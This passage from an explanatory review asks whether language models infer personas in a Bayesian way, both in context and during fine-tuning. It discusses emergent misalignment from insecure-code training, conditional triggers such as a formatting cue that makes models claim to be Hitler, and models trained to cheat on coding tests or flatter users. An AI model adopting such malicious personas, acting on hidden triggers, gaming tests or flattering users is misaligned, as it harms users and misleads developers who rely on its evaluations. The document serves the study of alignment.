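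Mixed prompts support the same conclusion. When 32 statements came partly from psychopathy and partly from interest in science, the weight on psychopathy rose almost in proportion to its share of the statements, with a correlation of 0.985. If 24 statements come from psychopathy and 8 from interest in science, and each shifts the log odds by 0.5 toward its own persona, a Bayesian who assumed a single persona would reach log odds of 8 in favor of psychopathy, which is near certainty. A Bayesian who thought that one speaker might mix the two would estimate the share as if it were a coin's bias, giving (24 + 1)/(32 + 2), or 0.74. The measured weights resemble the second answer, but they also resemble a plain average of the statements, which requires no inference about anyone's character.

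In the yes-or-no format, the persona weights correlated at 0.92 with the log odds of the model's answers. A high correlation was likely anyway, because both rise with the number of examples. Yan and colleagues call their persona evidence qualitative, because nobody can calculate the correct posterior for comparison, and they have not yet tested whether changing the persona weights changes what the model writes. They also assume that a persona's statements are exchangeable in the data. Shuffling the statements and comparing the hidden states would test whether the model treats them as exchangeable too.

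### Choosing a prompt by its effect on the posterior

If behavior depends on a posterior over latent tasks, an experimenter should be able to predict which prompts will produce a given behavior by working out how they shift that posterior. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, tested this in July 2026 on two small transformers, one trained on coin flips and one on two-state Markov chains. They scored each continuation by how well it met some goal, such as containing a certain share of ones. For the coin network, the expected score after a prompt *z* is

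$$J(z) = \int \mu(\theta)\; p(\theta \mid z)\, d\theta,$$

where μ(θ) is the average score of continuations from a coin with bias θ. They estimated the network's prior from its rollouts, using predictive Monte Carlo, and then searched for good prompts without running the network again.

The posterior also limits how far a prompt can shift a prediction. The coin network's training prior was Beta(½, ½), so six zeros lower an exact forecaster's probability of a one to 0.5/7, or about 0.07, which is the lowest any six-symbol prompt can make it.

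There are only 64 such prompts, so Baker and colleagues could rank them all. When the goal was to make the Markov network imitate a particular chain, the posterior-based search usually found one of the three best prompts, while a standard search using the network's gradients averaged between fifth and sixteenth place. When there were 50 symbols and the goal was to produce continuations that form balanced brackets, the gradient search did better, succeeding 61% of the time compared with at most about 2% for the posterior-based search. Versions of the posterior-based search that used the exact prior also failed, so errors in the estimated prior did not cause the failure. The posterior-based search's successes are modest evidence for sense (b), since predictions made from the posterior alone carried over to the trained network.

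Baker and colleagues define exchangeability for transformers and compare the prior implied by 5,000 rollouts with the true one. That comparison doesn't test exchangeability directly, because a network could draw a bias from the correct prior and then emit its ones and zeros in a regular pattern, and its frequencies would look the same.

Shuffling would reveal little about the coin network because it has one attention layer and no positional encoding, so reordering the flips can change its prediction only if the last flip changes. The Markov network has eight layers and encodes positions, so reorderings that keep the first symbol and all the transition counts would be a real test of it. Neither network involves personas. Baker and colleagues suggest personas as a natural application of their theory but expect real language models to fit it loosely at best.

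### Does a model's own output change its persona?

Under exact persona inference, a model's own replies don't change its persona probabilities on average. Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to a formal persona, which opens 80% of its replies with "Certainly", and 0.1 to a casual one, which does so 20% of the time. The model then opens with "Certainly" with probability 0.74, which raises the probability of the formal persona to 0.973. Any other opening lowers it to 0.692. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the average is still 0.9. If the replies keep distinguishing the two personas, about 90% of long conversations end with the formal one and 10% with the casual one. Settling into one persona is therefore compatible with Bayesian inference, but a model that starts with these probabilities and settles into the casual persona in most conversations is not Bayesian.

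*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. The suggested cause is attention decay, in which the instructions at the start lose influence as the conversation grows. Exact Bayesian updating about a fixed persona would not discount early evidence in this way, just as it would not discount early flips of a coin with a fixed bias. If the instructions gave the intended persona log odds of 6, and those log odds shrank by a fifth every round, the persona's probability would fall from 0.998 to 0.73 after eight rounds without any evidence against it.

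In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B drifted during conversations. They used an axis that runs from the average of many role-played characters to the default assistant. Another language model played the user for up to 15 turns. The activations stayed close to the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

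The latest user message predicted the position on the axis fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but hardly predicted the change since the previous reply (R² of 0.10). A model that accumulated evidence should show nearly the opposite pattern, because each new message would determine the change in log odds, while the level would depend on everything said so far. The models seem to have responded mostly to the latest message. This isn't conclusive, because messages within one conversation resemble each other and the position on the axis may not be a log odds. A Bayesian who expected the speaker's persona to change between turns would also favor recent messages. The experiment doesn't test the martingale property, because the user kept supplying new evidence.

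Persona shifts also don't build up steadily over long coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) copied a real session at 12 points, asked the model an unrelated question in each copy, such as what its favorite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't influence the rest of the session. Compared with filler text of the same length, the session made 17 of 23 models answer noticeably less like the usual assistant. The shift was often present at the first point and didn't grow steadily afterwards. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had a comparable effect, and one short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. If thousands of steps had each added evidence for another persona, one reminder should not have outweighed them. Most of the models were reading a transcript that another model had produced, so the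 results are limited evidence about how a model's own words affect it.

The closest evidence on that question comes from *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), in which two copies of the same model discussed a controversial topic for 20 turns. Numerical summaries of the text were similar for all models at first, then moved into regions characteristic of each model. This also happened when both copies had neutral roles, and repeated runs ended in similar regions. Ko and Geiping also cite a 2025 Anthropic report that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 turned to mutual gratitude and then to spiritual, symbolic language in more than 90% of cases.

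If that ending reflects a persona, exact inference requires the persona to have had a probability of about 0.9 at the start. That is possible, since a character could behave like an ordinary assistant for several turns before becoming mystical. These conversations also aren't rollouts in the required sense, because the partner's words come from another copy playing its own part rather than from the first copy's forecast of what a partner would say. The text also naturally changes between the opening of a discussion and its end, even if the speakers' characters don't.

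The questionnaire that Bigelow and colleagues used would allow a cleaner test. After some examples, the experimenter would ask the model more randomly chosen questions, sample its answers, add them to the prompt, and then measure its answers to new statements. The random questions carry no information about the persona, so an exact Bayesian's average probability of giving the persona's answer would stay the same. Under the fitted equation, the average would rise if an answer that contradicts the persona lowers the log odds as much as one that fits raises them. At log odds of 1, the probability of the persona's answer is 0.731. If each answer shifts the log odds by 0.1, one sampled answer raises the average probability to 0.740, and it keeps rising with each further answer.

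## Whether fine-tuning acts like Bayesian updating over personas

A prompt changes a model's persona for one conversation at most, but fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on a smaller dataset, can change it for all conversations. Marks and colleagues describe the effect of fine-tuning in Bayesian terms too. The main test case is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly. Fine-tuning appears to draw on characters that models already represent, but how far behavior shifts, and where, depends on factors that wouldn't matter under Bayes' rule.

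### The persona selection model

Under the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, pretraining gives a language model a distribution over personas. This distribution includes hypotheses that the Assistant, the character whose replies the model will later write, is helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training then updates the distribution with examples that pair an input *x* with a reply *y*. A hypothesis gains weight if the Assistant it describes would answer *x* with *y*, and loses weight otherwise. The result is a posterior over Assistant personas, which the prompt narrows further in each conversation.

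Marks and colleagues describe fine-tuning in Bayesian terms but give no formula for the size of an update. They leave open whether the Assistant's character explains all of an AI assistant's behavior. They also accept that post-training can teach new abilities, that the Assistant need not be one consistent character, and that a model may portray the Assistant badly.

They also discuss a stricter view, that fine-tuning is simply conditioning a predictive model on the training examples, and they think it somewhat too strong. One of their reasons is an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A user's message said that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, and stopped before giving the result. When heads meant a task the model preferred, it continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The underlying pretrained model typically gave each side about 50%. If fine-tuning only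 conditioned the model on evidence about the Assistant's character, it should not have changed the prediction for a user's coin flip.

### Why a gradient step is not conditioning

Evidence that in-context predictions are Bayesian would not establish that fine-tuning acts like Bayesian updating over personas. The log-loss argument for Bayesian predictions doesn't cover how a network's weights respond to later training. Fine-tuning also has a different optimum, because its loss is lowest when the network reproduces the fine-tuning data, whatever its earlier prior. That loss doesn't directly constrain replies to other kinds of prompt. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a network's agreement with Bayesian predictions does not show that gradient training is Bayesian conditioning over its weights.

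A small example shows the difference. Suppose a network's replies are a mixture of those of an ordinary persona and a malicious one, and training can adjust only *s*, the log odds of the malicious persona. Let *w* be that persona's current probability and *w*′ the probability that Bayes' rule would give it after one example. The two updates are

$$\text{Bayes: } s \leftarrow s + \log\frac{p(y \mid x, \text{malicious})}{p(y \mid x, \text{ordinary})}, \qquad \text{gradient: } s \leftarrow s + \eta\,(w' - w),$$

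where η is the learning rate, which the experimenter chooses.

Suppose *w* is 0.001 and the malicious persona is 50 times as likely to give the reply. Bayes' rule adds 3.9 to the log odds, which raises *w* to 0.048, while a gradient step with η = 1 adds only 0.047 to the log odds. Both updates raise *w*, but Bayes' rule makes the malicious persona the more likely one after two examples, while gradient descent needs 30 examples with η = 1 and nearly 2,900 with η = 0.01. Gradient descent also changes the network again on a second pass over the same examples, whereas a Bayesian would not count them twice.

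Real training can also change the personas. In the same mixture, the gradient that adjusts the ordinary persona has weight 1 − *w*′, about 0.95 at the first step. Training therefore mostly changes the ordinary persona so that it gives the bad reply, rather than making the network select the malicious persona. A network could also learn to give the bad reply to one kind of prompt, with little effect on any persona.

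The claim that fine-tuning acts like Bayesian updating is a version of sense (c), because senses (a) and (b) concern the predictions of a network with fixed weights.

### Emergent misalignment as inference

According to the Bayesian account of emergent misalignment, insecure code that nobody asked for is more likely to come from a malicious or careless author than from a competent, honest one. A model that learns to write such code as the Assistant should therefore assign a higher probability to the Assistant being malicious, and a malicious Assistant would also give bad answers about medicine or politics.

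With illustrative prior odds of 999 to 1 against a malicious persona and a likelihood ratio of 50 per example, one example brings the odds to about 20 to 1 against. A second brings them to

$$\frac{50 \times 50}{999} \approx 2.5$$

to 1 in favor, and a third to about 125 to 1. If the user asked for insecure code, an honest assistant would write it too. The ratio is then near 1, and the odds stay where they were.

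The ratio would have to be very close to 1, however. The original experiment, by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025, used 6,000 examples. If the examples were independent, a ratio of 1.002 for each would turn odds of 999 to 1 against into about 160 to 1 in favor. An exact Bayesian would be unmoved only if insecure code written on request carried almost no information about character, or if some of it counted slightly in the Assistant's favor.

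Betley and colleagues ran this control, using the same insecure code but changing the user messages to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated it with GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, and again found almost no misbehavior on the standard test questions. The Bayesian account predicts this result, which would be hard to explain if models simply imitated the code.

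Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, extended the idea by adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removing it for testing. This greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on three datasets. A prompt that described the subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similar prompt that did not mention them had no such effect. In a separate experiment on harmless traits, a prompt naming an invented character prevented a trait from spreading only after the model had learned that the character had that trait. The prompt's meaning therefore matters, as we would expect if the prompt explains the behavior away.

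Tan and colleagues explain the same results in a less Bayesian way. They argue that a prompt that makes the behavior less surprising leaves less error for training to correct, which reduces the pressure to change the model broadly. The two explanations overlap, because a reply that the prompt already makes likely under every persona is little evidence for one persona over another. But the models still wrote insecure code when the prompt was absent. Training had taught them the habit without the broad character, which persona selection alone can't explain.

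The control also fails in at least one smaller model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both versions of the code. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on unrequested insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the requested kind, the reverse of the expected order.

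Nadaf also calculated how the first training step would change the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Unrequested code pushed harder toward misalignment in 69% of groups of test prompts, so the gradient reflects the user's stated purpose. But the difference between the two versions was only about 7% of the push they shared, and a step on harmless chat pointed more strongly toward misalignment than a step on insecure code. In this model, the difference in evidence determined only a small part of the update.

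### Characters that are bad only in some contexts

A model that behaves well on standard questions can still misbehave on others. When Dubiński and colleagues framed the test questions to resemble the requests for educational code, the GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. The rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code and was only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

They found the same dependence after mixing good and bad data. One dataset was 20% fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on it gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When asked what to do on a boring fishing trip, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 0% for a road trip.

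Bayesian inference can accommodate this if the hypotheses include characters who are malicious only in certain situations. A character who was malicious everywhere would probably have poisoned some of the other recipes, so the harmless ones are evidence for the narrower hypothesis. The persona selection model allows for such characters, since the prompt still affects which persona the language model enacts. But a large enough set of conditional personas can fit almost any pattern after the fact, including a plain habit.

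Even so, some of the triggers are hard to explain as inference. In another experiment, the training data included 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, such as a fondness for Wagner. All 90 questions shared a formatting instruction. When given that instruction, GPT-4.1 models said their name was Hitler in 31% of replies, having inferred a known character from harmless facts.

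Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training under the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the training prompt. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also produced the claim at substantial rates, although a system that inferred a character from the prompt's meaning should have become less likely to adopt one. The words shared by the two prompts seem to have worked as a cue, which suggests that the models learned a local habit of switching persona.

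### Why thousands of examples leave behavior mixed

Emergently misaligned models misbehave only some of the time. Nadaf gives the original study's rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a planned set of 48. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives rates of roughly 20% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

With a likelihood ratio of 50, exact updating on 6,000 independent examples would bring the log odds in favor of the malicious persona to about 23,000. Similar examples carry overlapping information, but even if all 6,000 counted as only ten independent ones, the odds would be about 98 trillion to one. If the malicious persona always answers the test questions badly and the ordinary one never does, the dataset would have to count as about 1.4 independent examples to produce bad answers 20% of the time, and about 1.8 to produce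 them 50% of the time.

A much smaller likelihood ratio per example doesn't solve the problem. If 6,000 examples raise an exact Bayesian's probability from 0.1% to 20%, another 6,000 equally informative ones raise it to 98%. The probability is intermediate only briefly as it approaches certainty, so it would be a coincidence for different models to finish training in that range.

A defender of the Bayesian account could reply that the model may be certain of a single persona, who gives an openly bad answer to one question in five. An experimenter could check this by asking two questions in the same conversation. If the model enacts a thoroughly malicious persona in 20% of conversations and a harmless one in the rest, a bad first answer guarantees a bad second one. If it always enacts the same erratic persona, the second answer is bad 20% of the time, whatever the first answer was. The test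 would need to control for models' tendency to continue in the style of their earlier replies.

Certainty about an erratic persona would still not explain why emergent misalignment is easy to undo. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on small amounts of benign data reversed it, even when the data had nothing to do with alignment. Under Bayesian updating, so little data should not outweigh the evidence from thousands of earlier examples.

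The order of training also matters, which it would not under exact Bayesian updating if the examples were independent evidence about a fixed character. Dubiński and colleagues tested models with a system prompt that asked for answers in the form of a Python string. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. After training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful replies, it did so 0.41% of the time, although insecure code made up about 38% of the total. Exact updating predicts more misalignment from the larger share of insecure code, but the rate was more than fifty times lower. The comparison is rough because the datasets were not identical. Gradient training naturally gives more weight to recent data.

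A single probability of malice also can't explain the results for individual questions. On average, misalignment under the coding prompt rose with the share of insecure code. But when asked what it would wish for, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers most often at an intermediate share, and the drop at higher shares was larger than random variation between training runs could explain. If each additional insecure example only raised the probability of one malicious persona, no question should show such a peak.

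### Evidence that the persona existed beforehand

Evidence from inside the networks strengthens the case for selection. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identified a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of activations that could amplify or suppress misalignment. Marks and colleagues note that this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. They also cite research showing that both prompts and fine-tuning can shift activations along directions that represent traits such as "evil". They take this as a sign that fine-tuning resembles conditioning. These shared representations are good evidence that training uses existing concepts of character, but they don't show whether the weight on those concepts changes by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

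Nadaf tested whether such a representation is needed. Before any harmful training, Nadaf ran identical replies through the model after each of two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and one a cautious speaker, and recorded how the activations differed. The differences for four unrelated subjects overlapped heavily. Removing the shared directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

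This supports the idea that fine-tuning uses something already in the model. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so the experiment does not show that they matter only for how that behavior generalizes. Nadaf also extracted the directions from an instruction-tuned model, so they may not have come from pretraining.

Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects produced more broad misalignment than Nadaf's controls could explain. This result fits an inference account particularly well, because bad medical advice alone might come from someone who knows little medicine, whereas bad advice on four subjects suggests a problem with the adviser's character.

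### The same examples can spread differently

If training examples were simply evidence about a persona, it should not matter which of the network's layers an engineer allows to change. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that it does. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject and measured how often the behavior appeared there and on other subjects. They converted each rate *p* to a probit, the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*, and fitted

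$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

When training could change all layers, a single line fitted all five models well for most pairs of subjects. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved a model along that line. This pattern is consistent with a shared persona that grows stronger with training.

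The slope β depended on which layers were trained. For models that learned unsafe medical advice, the slope for home-repair advice was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. For unsafe behavior, training the later layers gave lower slopes in all ten pairs of subjects. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the behavior was about as common on new subjects as on the training subject. A Bayesian model could include the choice of layers as a parameter that sets how far evidence spreads between subjects, but Bayes' rule would not determine its value.

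The context of training matters too. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on four behaviors: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and cheating on coding tests. They trained each behavior under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. They defined narrowness as how much stronger a behavior was under its training prompt than under the others. Before training, they measured how far each model's average activations under each prompt were from those under its default prompt.

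The further a training prompt was from the default, the narrower the learning. The correlation between distance and narrowness averaged 0.72 across the four behaviors for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. (The abstract calls this a correlation with similarity, but prompts more similar to the default produced broader learning.) Zhao and colleagues propose that a default persona influences behavior under every prompt, with local personas on top of it. In their account, training near the default changes the shared persona, so the behavior spreads, while training far from it changes only a local one.

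They also moved a prompt toward the default before training the behavior. When the model learned to cheat under a "playful mentor" prompt, it cheated 18.5 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others. When they first trained the model to reply under this prompt as it would by default, the cheating spread to the other prompts and the difference vanished. This is better evidence than the correlation, but average activations reflect any similarity between prompts, not only similarity in persona. In one control, the distance hardly changed, yet flattery spread more to other prompts and cheating spread less.

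The hierarchy model has no priors or likelihoods, so its success does not directly support sense (c). It also describes a change to a persona more than a choice among personas. A language model that learns to mention goblins in every context has probably not identified a goblin-loving character from its pretraining. When Zhao and colleagues penalized changes to the default replies, the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5% in Qwen3-4B, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. The same goblin examples could therefore produce either a general trait or one mostly limited to the training prompt.

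### Recognizing a persona from facts learned in training

A more direct test of persona inference is to teach a model about several characters and then see whether it recognizes one from that character's behavior. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson did this in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) with three invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of the chatbots, without any examples of their replies.

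The first experiment put the evidence in the prompt. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time with no examples and at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, a likelihood ratio of at least 5.5. It did not identify the other two chatbots, and vowel-heavy replies made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. Across the two models, one success in six attempts shows that such inference is possible but does not show that it is dependable.

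In the second experiment, Imran and colleagues provided the evidence through fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. After four rounds, half of the words from the model that had the description of Axolotl began with vowels, a level that a model without the descriptions reached only after seven.

The model's stated identity did not follow its behavior. The rate at which it called itself Axolotl peaked after the second round and was below its starting value from the sixth round on. A Bayesian would have become more confident in Axolotl with each round of more typical replies. Imran and colleagues suggest that the model may have been forgetting its earlier training, which can happen with gradient updates but not with conditioning. The early rounds fit the idea that the model was selecting a persona it already knew, but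 the later ones look more like repeated training of a habit.

### Character training in practice

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that training a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas resembling a safety test improved its results on that test but not on separate audits. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, improved behavior more widely, although these texts looked nothing like the test.

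The persona selection model is consistent with the stories helping, since they describe a character the Assistant could resemble. It is harder to explain why the dilemmas failed, because good behavior under pressure should be evidence of good character, unless the language model mostly learns how the Assistant behaves in that kind of dilemma.

The second outcome seems to be common. Jack Lindsey, one of the three people who proposed the persona selection model, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. If most training examples worked by selecting a whole character, narrow changes would be the exception, and a developer could infer an assistant's general character from its behavior in training. When training produces local habits instead, the developer has to test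 each new context separately.
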